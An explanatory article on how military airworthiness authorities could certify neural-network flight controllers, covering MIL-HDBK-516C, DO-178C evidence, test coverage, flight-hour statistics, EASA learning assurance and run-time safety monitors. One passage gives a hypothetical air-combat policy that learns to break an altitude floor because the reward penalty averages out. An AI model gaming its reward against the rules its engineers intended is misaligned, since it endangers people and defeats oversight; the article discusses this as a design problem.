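# Airworthiness certification and run-time assurance for AI-flown military aircraft

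## How military aircraft are approved to fly, and what a learned controller is

Airworthiness certification is the process by which an official body decides whether an aircraft is safe enough to fly in a stated configuration and for a stated use. For software, the decision has long rested on engineers writing down what the software must do and then showing that it does so. Some military aircraft now fly under learned controllers, which are neural networks whose behaviour comes from training. The US Air Force has flown such networks on the X-62A, a modified F-16, and it wants autonomous software in the uncrewed fighters of its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. Nobody wrote down, case by case, what these networks should do, so engineers have no such description to check them against. A common remedy is run-time assurance, in which a simpler, verified component monitors the network in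 flight and overrides it when safety requires.

### Who approves a military aircraft

Armed services certify their own aircraft, while a civil regulator certifies civil aircraft, which in the United States is the job of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The US Department of Defense requires an airworthiness assessment for every air system that it owns, leases, operates, uses, designs or modifies, but it leaves the authority and policy for the assessment to the individual military departments.

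The Air Force's airworthiness authority is the general who commands Air Force Materiel Command. Under the current policy directive, the Department of the Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2025), that general appoints a Technical Airworthiness Authority, a senior engineer whose organisation assesses designs and issues approvals. The directive requires the airworthiness office to be "sufficiently independent" of the people who buy and operate the aircraft. The buyers, operators and certifiers all answer to the Secretary of the Air Force, so this independence exists only within the service.

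Civil approvals still count as evidence. For example, the Air Force keeps FAA type certification for its passenger-carrying versions of commercial aircraft. But according to the Department of the Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2024), a more detailed instruction under the directive, an FAA certificate is not enough by itself, and military engineers look for gaps between what the FAA approved and how the Air Force intends to use the aircraft. When a timely assessment is not feasible, the 2025 directive lets military commanders fly the mission anyway, with prudent measures to reduce the risk.

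### From criteria to a signature

The US Air Force's *Airworthiness Process Overview and Terminology* (2021) sets out the steps in order. The programme office, the team that buys and manages the aircraft, first agrees a plan with the technical authority. The office then draws up the certification basis, which lists the criteria, standards and methods of compliance the authority will use to judge this one design.

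The raw material for that list is MIL-HDBK-516C, a Department of Defense handbook of airworthiness criteria from December 2014. GlobalSpec's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2014), a catalogue entry for the handbook, gives its length as 527 pages and notes that it is for guidance only, so that nobody can cite it as a requirement. Its criteria acquire force when the authority approves a certification basis that contains them. (A successor is on the way: Dayton Aerospace, a consultancy, expects existing contracts to stay with 516C and new ones to adopt 516D.)

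In *Fundamentals of USAF Airworthiness Process*, a 2017 briefing from the Air Force's airworthiness office, Mueller explains the three parts of the list by comparing them to a high jump. The criterion, which is not negotiable, is that the athlete must clear the bar without knocking it off. The standard is the height of the bar, which may differ between a fighter and a tanker. The method of compliance is the kind of proof the judges will accept: a measured jump, a jump that someone watches, or evidence that the athlete has done it before.

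The Department of Defense's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2004), an early edition of the handbook, includes tailoring rules that allow a programme to set aside a criterion that does not apply, provided it records the reason. The programme may not delete or modify a criterion that does apply, and it must write new criteria for any capability that the handbook does not fully address. An older US Air Force bulletin adds that the choice of criteria is "totally independent" of the later finding of compliance, so the criteria are set before anyone knows whether the aircraft can meet them.

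The programme's chief engineer then compiles a compliance report, which maps test results, analyses and other data to each criterion. According to Mueller, the programme office is responsible for showing that the design complies, and the authority decides whether it does. If the design falls short of a criterion, the engineers treat the shortfall as a sign of a possible hazard and estimate how severe the resulting mishap would be and how often it would happen. The risk matrix in Mueller's briefing uses mishaps per 100,000 flight hours. Its highest band starts at 100, and its lowest is below 0.001, or less than one mishap in 100 million hours.

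Flight testing cannot demonstrate a rate that low, because a test team would need roughly 300 million hours without such a mishap to be 95% confident of it from flying alone. Much of the evidence for software is therefore design assurance, meaning confidence that engineers gain before flight from how they specified, built, reviewed and tested the software.

A named official in the chain of command or acquisition, not the engineer who assessed the risk, must then accept whatever risk remains. The technical authority reviews the assessment of any serious or high risk. Under a change that the Department of the Air Force made in April 2024, the service's acquisition executive accepts the high risks inherent in a major programme's design once, before first flight, and the test organisation manages the risks of testing after that. Earlier programmes had gone through several rounds of acceptance.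 Dayton Aerospace's *USAF Airworthiness Certification Library* lists a new edition of the instruction from June 2025, so details of who signs what may have changed. The authority grants a flight release only after an official has formally taken responsibility for each known shortfall.

### Permission to test and approval for service

The authority issues one of two kinds of approval, which older documents call flight authorizations. According to the US Air Force's *Airworthiness Approvals* (2022), it issues a Military Type Certificate to a design that substantially complies with its certification basis. An outstanding serious or high risk is evidence that the design does not, but the authority may still issue the certificate. A design that does not substantially comply can receive a Military Flight Release, which carries restrictions and expires on a date or at an event such as the end of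 a test programme.

Every developmental flight test needs a release, even when the aircraft type already holds a certificate. The release typically limits flying to approved test plans, pilot training for the test, and ferry flights. The authority can also issue an operational release, which puts a design into service before it has a type certificate. A special release covers cases where nobody has determined whether the whole system complies with an approved certification basis. The authority grants it by exception, when there is a compelling military need and an official has accepted the risks.

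Both documents approve a design. For each aircraft, the programme manager issues a third document, the Military Certificate of Airworthiness, which certifies that the aircraft matches the approved configuration and is in a condition for safe flight.

A test flight under a neural network shows that officials accepted the risk of that test under its limits, but not that the network met the standard for routine service. During developmental testing, the Department of the Air Force expects an aircraft to miss some of the handbook's criteria and relies on operating limits and test conditions to compensate. The Air Force Test Center, which runs much of the service's flight testing, could approve some test modifications locally. A memorandum attached to its *Airworthiness* (2025) let chief engineers sign releases for modifications that met the handbook's criteria and had no potentially significant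 effect on airworthiness. If a modification missed any section of the handbook, the draft release went to the centre's director of engineering.

### What the handbook requires of software

MIL-HDBK-516C has a section for each engineering discipline, from structures and propulsion to crew systems and passenger safety. Section 14 covers system safety, and Section 15 covers computer systems and software. A flight controller has to satisfy other sections too, notably the one on stability and control, but most of the difficulty in certifying a learned controller comes from Sections 14 and 15.

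Section 14 requires a programme to identify hazards and eliminate them through design or reduce them. In the 2004 edition, the section had three parts: the overall safety programme, safety requirements on the design, and a separate software safety programme. Criterion 14.3.3 of the current version calls for an evaluation of the software to show that it does not contribute to hazardous events.

Section 15 covers the computers that carry out the aircraft's functions, including their overall arrangement, how functions run across them, and each processing element. Criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying all of the functions. The strictest requirements apply to safety-critical functions, whose failure or incorrect operation would directly cause a mishap in one of the two most severe categories. For each of these functions, engineers trace all the components it needs, which the US Air Force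 calls a thread. The thread for pitch control would run from the sensors through the data links and the flight computer, with its software, to the actuators and their power supply. The analysis has to show that engineers have identified every item on the thread and that their verification covers it from end to end. Air Force guidance and DO-178C, the corresponding guidance for civil aircraft, also set expectations for the software and the process used to develop it.

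### The control loop and the learned controller

A flight control system works as a loop. Sensors measure the aircraft's state, such as its speed, attitude and rate of turn. A controller compares the measurements with the targets set by the pilot or autopilot and computes a command. Actuators then move the control surfaces, and the aircraft responds. This loop repeats many times a second.

The classic controller is a short formula. If $e$ is the error between the desired and the measured pitch angle, a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller commands

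$$u = K_p\,e + K_i \int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

The three terms respond to the present error, the error that has built up over time, and how fast the error is changing. An engineer chooses the three gains $K$, usually a different set for each region of speed and altitude. The engineer can also calculate how much delay or how large a change in the aircraft's response the loop will tolerate before it starts to oscillate, and a reviewer can check the reason for every number.

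A learned controller puts a trained function in the same place in the loop. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Its product is a policy, written $a = \pi_\theta(o)$: a rule that turns an observation $o$ (the sensor readings) into an action $a$ (the command). In a neural network the rule consists of layers of weighted sums, and $\theta$ stands for all the weights, often many thousands of them or more. Training starts with arbitrary weights. The policy flies a simulated aircraft, a reward function written by the engineers scores each moment $t$ with a number $r_t$, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so as to increase the expected total

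$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for a little less. After a very large number of simulated steps the policy may fly extremely well. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, a study of how such controllers might satisfy MIL-HDBK-516C, point to networks that have outperformed humans in military flight scenarios.

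The engineers specify what earns points, not what the command should be in a given situation, so the policy can learn commands they did not intend. Suppose that a policy for air combat earns points for keeping its nose on an opponent and loses 100 points for dropping below a minimum altitude. If a steep dive gains 10 points and breaks the altitude floor one time in twenty, the average penalty is only 5 points, so training favors the dive even though the engineers meant the floor as a rule. A larger penalty would fix this case, but it would not help in situations that the simulator never produced, where no reward has shaped the network's output.

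### Frozen networks and networks that keep learning

Whether the weights change after training makes a large difference to certification. In a frozen network they stay fixed, so the network that engineers tested is the one that flies, and the same inputs give the same command every time unless its designers build in random choice. With online learning, the weights keep changing in flight in response to new data.

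The US Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), an advisory to programme offices, groups neural networks and machine learning with "similar non-deterministic algorithms". The term "non-deterministic" is misleading for a frozen network, because its output is repeatable. The difficulty is that nobody can list in advance its outputs for every situation the aircraft might meet.

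Online learning has this difficulty and a worse one, because an approval covers a documented configuration and the Air Force requires a new approval when that configuration changes. Under a literal reading of that rule, a network that updates its own weights leaves its approved configuration with the first update. A programme could argue that the approved item is the learning algorithm together with its limits, but it would then have to show that every set of weights the algorithm could reach is safe. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), the United Kingdom's military air safety regulator, expects adaptive systems in safety-related functions to bring "significant certification challenges" until engineers better understand how to assure them.

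### Where the approval process breaks

Rowanhill and colleagues put the logic behind the handbook into one line:

$$C_v \wedge V_v \;\therefore\; V_p$$

If engineers have verified the required properties of the controller ($C_v$) and of the vehicle ($V_v$), they may conclude that the aircraft has the safety properties it needs ($V_p$), such as staying inside a boundary or avoiding collisions. Rowanhill and colleagues argue that the handbook implicitly assumes a controller simple enough to verify directly, such as a PID controller. They reviewed the control-related criteria of Sections 14 and 15 with a neural network in mind and identified only two, 14.3.3 and 15.2.3, as hard to meet by the usual methods. Both criteria concern what the control function does, and they call it impractical to verify that function completely for a complex network.

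A programme can require that an aircraft flown by a learned controller never descend below a given altitude, and can test for it. But the controller lacks the intermediate layer of smaller requirements found in conventional software, each met by specific lines of code and checked by a test of those lines. Developers instead express the requirement through a reward and a set of simulated flights. Training then produces thousands of weights, none of which a reviewer can match to any part of the requirement. The difference is partly one of degree, because conventional software can also behave in ways its developers did not expect, though they can usually find the line at fault.

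The Air Force says these designs typically do not meet all of the Section 15 expectations. Its advisory does not forbid them in safety-critical functions, but it warns programme offices that the designs may need special architectures and tailored standards and methods of compliance. It also recommends involving the authority's engineers early in development.

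## Why the usual software process does not work for a trained network

Civil aircraft makers follow DO-178C to show that flight software meets its requirements. RTCA, a US standards body, published this guidance in 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issues the same guidance as ED-12C. A certifier checks a chain of evidence linking the aircraft's requirements to individual lines of code and the tests of those lines, rather than measuring how often the software fails. A trained network has requirements and working code, but most of the evidence linking them is missing.

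The process has a very good safety record. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI by statistics, reports that no recorded commercial crash traces to a failure in software certified this way. That claim depends on what counts as a failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, largely as its requirements specified. DO-178C protects strongly against code that departs from its requirements but much less against bad requirements.

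### How military programmes use DO-178C

The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes the guidance as one acceptable means of compliance. Even civil applicants may therefore choose another, but those who choose the guidance must follow it in full.

Military programmes have more freedom than civil ones but mostly end up using DO-178 too. In *DO-178 continues to adapt to emerging digital technologies* (Military Embedded Systems, 2021), Vance Hilderman of AFuzion, which sells DO-178C plans and templates, says that older military software was well tested from the outside but that nobody really knew what was inside it. He describes DO-178 as now almost mandatory for militaries. Schrage's *Open IMA*, a 2023 Georgia Tech presentation, says the US military has to accept DO-178 for software because it has no equivalent standard of its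 own for developing aircraft.

Uncrewed aircraft have been the exception. Hilderman said the US military needed Predators and Global Hawks quickly in Iraq and Afghanistan and was "a little less formal" about the guidance. Richard Jaenicke of Green Hills Software, which sells operating systems for avionics, said in the same article that most uncrewed aircraft were still finding a way around it.

### The chain of evidence

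The process starts with a safety assessment, which asks what would happen if the software went wrong. Australia's military regulator, DASA, sets the assurance level by the worst credible failure, and DO-178C works the same way. The level then determines how much of the code the tests must exercise, as Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* summarises:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Coverage the tests must reach |
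|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | As B, plus modified condition/decision coverage and a check of the compiled code against the source |
| B | Hazardous | As C, plus every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | As D, plus every statement, the links between components, and abnormal inputs |
| D | Minor | Every requirement |
| E | None | None |

Engineers next write high-level requirements, which define what the software must do, and break them into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) describes the links that the team must keep between the two levels, and from there to the design, code and tests. For an autopilot that must hold a selected altitude, one low-level requirement might limit the pitch command to 10 degrees when the altitude error exceeds 200 feet. A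 few lines of code implement it. A reviewer can trace the requirement to those lines, or trace any line back to the requirement behind it. Tracing backward exposes code that no requirement calls for.

Testers write tests from the requirements, not the code. For the pitch limit, they would try errors just below, at and just above 200 feet, and then some absurd values. They then measure structural coverage, the share of the code that those tests ran. A line that never ran points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that should not be there.

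The strictest measure is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A decision is a choice in the code, and its conditions are the true-or-false facts on which the choice depends. MC/DC requires the tests to run every entry and exit point, produce both outcomes of every decision and give every condition both values. As *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains, the tests must also show each condition changing the outcome by itself. Suppose that a warning sounds when the landing gear is up and either the altitude is low or the flaps are down. Four tests are enough:

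| Test | Gear up | Altitude low | Flaps down | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the gear, tests 1 and 3 only in the altitude, and tests 3 and 4 only in the flaps. If a programmer had typed "and" where the requirement says "or", the code would give the wrong answer in test 1. Three conditions have only eight combinations, so the reduction in tests is small here, but a decision with ten conditions can need as few as 11 tests instead of the 1,024 needed to cover every combination.

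### Weights trace to no requirement

A small learned controller with 12 sensor inputs, two layers of 64 neurons and four outputs contains 5,252 trained numbers, and no low-level requirement specifies what any of them should be. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that the training process and the weights have replaced source code, and that the requirements document specifies neither. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) also identifies low-level requirements and their verification as the main difference from traditional software.

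A network's weights nominally fit a DO-178C category called a Parameter Data Item, a set of values, held apart from the code, that changes what the software does. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) puts a network's trained parameters in this category. The project it describes models the algorithm in Scade, a design tool, and uses a qualified code generator, which lets it skip low-level tests of the generated code. This kind of evidence can show that the flight computer calculates the trained function correctly, but not that the function estimates a helicopter's weight well, so the project also works to ED-324, a new standard for machine learning. A table of maximum flap speeds could also be a Parameter Data Item, but a reviewer could check each speed against a requirement, which they could not do with each weight in a network.

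### Tests without expected answers

A test needs an expected answer. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a NASA survey, Goodloe defines ordinary software as correct if, whenever it runs with a condition $\psi$ true, it finishes in a state where $\varphi$ is true. For the pitch limit, $\psi$ is an altitude error above 200 feet and $\varphi$ is a pitch command of at most 10 degrees. Goodloe uses the term "actionable specification" for a requirement that engineers can refine to this level of detail.

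For a network trained for air combat, engineers can write $\varphi$ as a rule for the whole flight, such as never descending below a set altitude, but they cannot write it for a single command because nobody knows the correct stick input at a given instant of a turning fight. This problem is more serious for some jobs than for others. Goodloe gives ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that advises aircraft which way to manoeuvre, as a counterexample. Engineers know how to build such a system conventionally, so they can state what a network doing the same job should output.

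A passed test is also weaker evidence about nearby cases for a network than for conventional software. In the autopilot, errors of 250 and 300 feet run through the same lines of code, so a test at one is good evidence about the other, and the tester knows from the requirement that the behaviour changes at 200 feet. The most common kind of network divides its inputs into a very large number of small regions and applies a different linear formula in each. Training determines the boundaries between these regions, no requirement mentions them, and the tester does not know where they are.

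### Full coverage with almost any weights

Structural coverage fails in a stranger way, because a network passes it too easily. Most small controllers use ReLU neurons, which add up their weighted inputs and replace any negative total with zero. The code for a whole layer can be this short:

```
for each neuron i:
    s = b[i]
    for each input j:
        s = s + W[i][j] * x[j]
    y[i] = max(0, s)
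```

If the processor computes `max` without branching, a single test input runs every statement, and the only decisions are whether the loops have finished. If the programmer writes `max` as an if-statement, the tests also need one neuron with a negative total and one without, and a single input nearly always provides both. In both cases, a few tests achieve full MC/DC. If all 5,252 weights were replaced with random numbers, the same tests would very probably still achieve full coverage, even though the controller could not keep an aircraft in the air.

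Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, seem to reach the opposite result for ReLU. They write that full coverage is trivial for networks built from tanh, a smooth curve with no branches, but intractable for ReLU networks. Their result concerns combinations of neuron states. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so the 128 neurons in the example have up to $2^{128}$ on-off patterns, too many for any test campaign to cover. DO-178C coverage instead applies to the code as written, and in the short loop above all the neurons share one decision. Full coverage can therefore be trivial or impossible depending on how the programmer writes the code, so it gives the certifier very little information about how the aircraft will fly.

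Researchers have tried to solve this problem by measuring test coverage over neurons instead of lines of code. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* proposes coverage criteria, modelled on MC/DC, for networks. Goodloe considers a simpler criterion, that the tests activate every neuron, and finds it easy to meet but "not very meaningful". Cheng and colleagues give what seems to be the underlying reason, which is that an engineer can decide what a condition in a program means but cannot enforce a meaning on an individual neuron.

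They would rather count the situations in the test set. Their example, from driving, has 20 conditions (weather, road layout and so on) with three values each, which makes 3,486,784,401 combinations. If the tests only have to include every pair of values from different conditions, there are 1,710 pairs to cover, and each test covers 190 of them. This at least measures something that matters to safety, though the tests could still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine.

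### Determinism, opacity and unfamiliar inputs

People often explain all of this by saying that neural networks are non-deterministic, as *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* does. Vendors disagree about this. Hilderman said that a deep neural network gives a different answer for the same inputs. In the same article, Mike Pyne of CoreAVI, which makes graphics software for avionics, said that learning is non-deterministic but that engineers can configure the deployed software to satisfy certifiers.

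Pyne is closer to the truth, since a frozen network gives the same output each time it receives the same input. Tiny differences can still appear, because computers round their sums and a parallel processor may add numbers in a varying order. This comes from the computer rather than the network, and it affects ordinary software too. The US Air Force's *Multicore Processor Environments Supporting Safety Critical Functions* (2022) warns that multicore processors can behave non-deterministically when their cores compete for memory, even when no machine learning is involved.

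A reviewer can read every weight of a frozen network and still not know why it commands a left turn. This opacity makes tracing and code review ineffective, even if the network's behavior is repeatable.

A third problem is the response to inputs that differ from the training data, sometimes only slightly. Goodloe notes that tiny changes to an image, too small for a person to notice, can change a network's classification of it. The usual way to state the absence of this fault at an input $x_0$ is

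$$\lVert x - x_0\rVert \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; N(x) = N(x_0)$$

which says that no change smaller than $\delta$ alters the answer $N$. For a controller, whose output is a number, the sensible version is that the command may change only a little. Larger departures cause trouble of another kind. If training covered speeds from 200 to 500 knots, a ReLU network will still produce a command at 600, by extending whatever straight-line formula applies out there, and nothing in the command marks it as a guess. A perfectly deterministic network will make the same bad guess every time. An authority that demanded determinism and stopped there could therefore approve a dangerous controller.

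### How many flight hours would be enough

If the inside of the network yields so little evidence, a programme might hope to fly it until the results speak for themselves. Assume that failures occur at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$, that chance must be no more than 5%:

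$$e^{-\lambda T} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \ge \frac{3.0}{\lambda}$$

The usual civil target for catastrophic failures on an airliner is no more than one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 3 billion flight hours without a failure. A fleet of 150 aircraft, each flying 300 hours a year, accumulates 45,000 hours a year.

| Rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours | Time for the fleet |
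|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 67,000 years |
| 1 in 100 million (top of the lowest band in the Air Force's risk matrix) | 300 million | 6,700 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 67 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 6.7 years |
| 1 in 1,000 (bottom of the matrix's highest band) | 3,000 | 24 days |

These figures are a best case because they assume no failures during testing. A single failure would raise the first requirement from 3.0 to about 4.7 billion hours. The calculation also assumes that the test flights resemble service, that failures are independent, and that the software never changes. Independence is doubtful for a fleet flying identical networks, since unfamiliar weather could cause failures in many aircraft on the same day. Retraining changes the software, so strictly the count of test hours then restarts from zero.

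Simulation can accumulate flight hours quickly. A thousand simulators, each running at 100 times real speed, would log 3 billion hours in about three and a half years. Those hours would demonstrate the failure rate only in the simulator, where the network was probably trained. Somebody would still have to show that the simulator includes the rare conditions that cause crashes.

Testing cannot establish the failure rate of conventional flight software either. Nobody flew 3 billion hours to approve an airliner's software, and DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software. Certification relies on the development process instead. The Military Aviation Authority says of AI, as of other complex software, that testing every foreseeable condition is infeasible and "no substitute for appropriate development assurance". A learned controller is harder to certify than conventional software because much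 of that development assurance is also unavailable for it.

### Whether the civil target suits an uncrewed aircraft

One in a billion is a target for aircraft full of passengers. It is hard to defend for an aircraft with nobody on board, where the main concern is the danger to other people. Suppose a controller destroys its aircraft once in 100,000 hours. Over a remote range where one crash in 1,000 kills someone, that is one fatal accident in 100 million hours. Over a town where one crash in ten kills someone, it is one in a million hours. The Military Aviation Authority applies this logic to uncrewed aircraft that do not need full certification, scaling its scrutiny to the risk to life, the technology and the intended use. Where AI replaces existing software or a human decision, the Authority suggests that a target at least equivalent overall to the old one may be appropriate.

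The target can only be lowered so far, because an uncrewed fighter may fly close to crewed ones and share their airfields. Losing the aircraft is itself a mishap, so its flight controls remain safety-critical even over an empty desert. Jaenicke also pointed out that an uncrewed aircraft has no pilot as a backup, so it may need an additional layer of protection.

Relaxing the target only partly helps. At one loss per million flight hours, the fleet in the table would need 67 years to demonstrate the rate. Flight hours alone become realistic evidence only at around one loss per 100,000 hours, and even then the aircraft must be in service for years to accumulate them. An official deciding whether to approve the first flight would not have that evidence.

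### The Air Force's advisory and what has followed it

The US Air Force's main public statement on the problem is still AA-22-02, the two-page advisory of 26 October 2022 introduced earlier. It largely agrees with the diagnosis above. In its account, traditional software has a finite set of states and predefined data and control flow, while learned software does not have pre-programmed behaviour, so the usual tests and analyses may be insufficient. The advisory refers to AC-17-01, the circular *Verification Expectations for Select Section 15 Criteria* of 23 March 2017, for a description of the evidence that learned designs typically fail to supply. The circular's sixth attachment sets out the attributes expected of the software and of the process behind it.

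The advisory gives much less guidance on what a programme should do instead. The Air Force's advisory on multicore processors, issued the same day, includes pages of draft standards, each paired with a method of compliance, that a programme office can add to its certification basis. AA-22-02 has no draft standards, only the general advice described earlier. It is also not binding, because the US Air Force requires compliance with its airworthiness bulletins but not with its advisories.

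No later public guidance appears to have replaced AA-22-02. Dayton Aerospace's library lists it among current documents, and none of the nine newer entries, the latest from June 2025, mentions AI in its title. The larger change since then is a new edition of the handbook. It succeeded 516C on 29 May 2026, according to lesliehenry1's *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria*, a notice on Dayton Aerospace's website. The notice describes a new layout that separates the verification needed before flight testing from the rest, and does not mention AI. AA-22-02 applies to every version of the handbook, so the new edition does not cancel it by itself.

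The new edition might still change how the handbook treats learned software. Dayton Aerospace's *Preparing for MIL-HDBK-516D* (2025), written a year before the edition was published, expected it to drop most of its process criteria and give each standard a specific, measurable outcome. A programme would then need fewer of the documents that it cannot produce for a network. But it would still have to show that the network achieves the outcome, and Dayton Aerospace expected that evidence to keep coming from sound engineering processes.

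The more recent British guidance, from October 2025, is more direct about the remedy. The Military Aviation Authority says it cannot yet prescribe a way to resolve the differences without relying on the aircraft's architecture. It recommends designs that make the AI component less critical, including safety monitors built by traditional methods to limit what the whole system can do.

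## What can be shown about the network itself

Civil regulators and standards bodies are trying to replace the missing evidence with evidence about the data and the training. Researchers in formal verification instead try to prove that a finished network never produces a forbidden output. Both approaches can contribute to an approval, but neither is yet enough for a network that learned air combat by reinforcement learning.

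### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies civil aircraft in the EU, calls its approach learning assurance. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, reproduce EASA's definition in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, which compares European and American policy. Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process so that the model meets its requirements at a stated level of performance. The model must also generalise, or perform well on inputs outside its training data, and be robust to small disturbances.

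*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), an FAA-sponsored study, provides a convenient example of the steps. After touchdown, its network estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline and at what angle.

The developer first defines the operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which the network has to work. For the runway network, these would include the lighting, the weather and the distance from the centreline. Its training images came from a flight simulator and showed one runway in four lighting conditions. A version trained only on afternoon images had a mean squared error (summed over both outputs) of 3.3 in the afternoon and 68.9 at night. A version trained on all four conditions had a night error of 15.7, which was still four times its own afternoon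 error.

Engineers cannot trace a network's output to a requirement, but they can check whether the input lay within the conditions declared in the ODD. In EASA's latest draft guidance, the ODD therefore also makes up for some of the lost traceability. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft, reports that EASA calls the ODD a "proxy".

The developer must also show that the data is correctly labelled and covers the ODD without important gaps, and must keep separate sets for training and testing. Training happens offline, on the ground. The developer records the data, tools and settings used for each version so that an investigator can later work out how a particular model was produced.

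The developer then verifies the trained model on data it has never processed. EASA also wants a quantified limit on how much worse the model could perform on new inputs. If the runway network made no serious errors on its 26,396 test images, the arithmetic used for flight hours would give 95% confidence that such errors occur in fewer than about 1 in 8,800 images. That figure assumes the images are independent, but the simulated camera took one every second, so neighbouring images are nearly alike.

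The last step is to verify the implementation. Developers train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a much smaller flight computer. The conversion can change the network's output slightly, so they must show that it has not degraded the model. DO-178C still applies to the code. Engineers usually draw development as a V, with specification on the way down and verification on the way up. They draw this process as a W because it adds a second V for data and training.

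### The joint standard, EASA and the FAA

SAE International, an American standards body, and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, based on the same process. According to their committee presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the draft treats the network and its data processing as one unit and leaves the existing standards in force for everything around it. The first issue covers only supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer, and only models that do not adapt in service. A developer whose safety assessment calls for level A or B cannot use it.

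The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, while EUROCAE had listed a target of 31 December 2026. The document will not cover reinforcement learning until its second issue.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is uneasy about the draft's emphasis on the development process. It would rather evaluate the model that actually flies. In meetings with industry, it listed the characteristics on which it expects applicants to set requirements:

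- how closely the output matches the data
- how the model behaves inside and outside its ODD
- its expected error on new inputs
- the statistical confidence in its output
- its sensitivity to small changes in the input
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

This is close to what Dayton Aerospace expected of the new military handbook, which was a measurable outcome for each standard. It may suit a military authority better than a process standard would.

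The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI starts with frozen networks, which it calls "learned" AI, in low-risk uses. An early case is a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruise altitudes to pilots. The FAA and Collins agreed on a means of compliance for it. The network is a level D function, the pilot decides whether to follow its advice, and it replaces a slower conventional algorithm. A network flying a fighter would have none of these advantages.

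EASA has moved in the other direction, from general guidance towards particular applications. Under its March 2024 guidance, it would initially accept only offline supervised learning, and nothing at level A or B. In November 2025 it proposed formal rules. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, these cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave reinforcement learning for later. EASA (2026) then released a draft third issue of the guidance for comment until 12 August 2026. The draft is not binding, but it is the first of these documents to address reinforcement learning, the kind of training that produced the AI pilots. It also addresses operations with no person present.

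### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The FAA and NASA are also considering a method called Overarching Properties, which does not prescribe a development process. The developer instead argues that the finished product has three properties:

- **Intent:** the specified behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want.
- **Correctness:** the implementation does what the specification says, under foreseeable operating conditions.
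- **Innocuity:** any part of the implementation that the specification does not require has no unacceptable impact.

Paul and colleagues tried this on the runway network, which they assumed to be level A. Three cameras feed three networks, and a conventional flight management system combines the networks' estimates and steers through the autopilot. A filter in front of each network rejects images unlike the training data. The study's lowest-level requirement is that the training set include every known, non-malicious variation that can affect the network's output.

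Innocuity was the hardest property to argue, because nobody can divide a network into required and unrequired parts. Paul and colleagues therefore list the ways the network could fail and require a mitigation for each, either in the network's requirements or in the equipment that receives its output. For example, the flight management system must announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

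This requirement is sensible, but it would miss a shared error. If the three networks are copies of one another, an unfamiliar runway marking could lead all three to the same wrong answer. Paul and colleagues acknowledge the more general problem that it is hard to prove a list of failure conditions is complete. Their argument for innocuity depends heavily on conventional components outside the network.

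### What this leaves out for a reinforcement-learned pilot

| Framework | Status | Training it covers | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance, Issue 02 | Published March 2024 | Mainly offline supervised | No level A or B at first |
| EASA proposed rules | Proposed November 2025 | Supervised and unsupervised | Assisting or teaming with people |
| EASA guidance, Issue 03 | Draft, June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning | Adds operation with no person present |
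| ARP6983/ED-324, Issue 1 | Draft in August 2025 | Offline supervised | Up to level C |
| FAA roadmap | Published 2024 | Fixed models first | Low-risk uses first |
| Overarching Properties, as Paul and colleagues apply them | Research, July 2026 | Offline supervised | Level A, by assumption |

A standard for supervised learning does not cover an AI pilot, even one whose weights are frozen. The runway network's developers can measure its error as the difference between its estimate and the true position. An air combat policy has no such true answers to be compared with, and its training data come from its own simulated flights, so the data change whenever the policy does.

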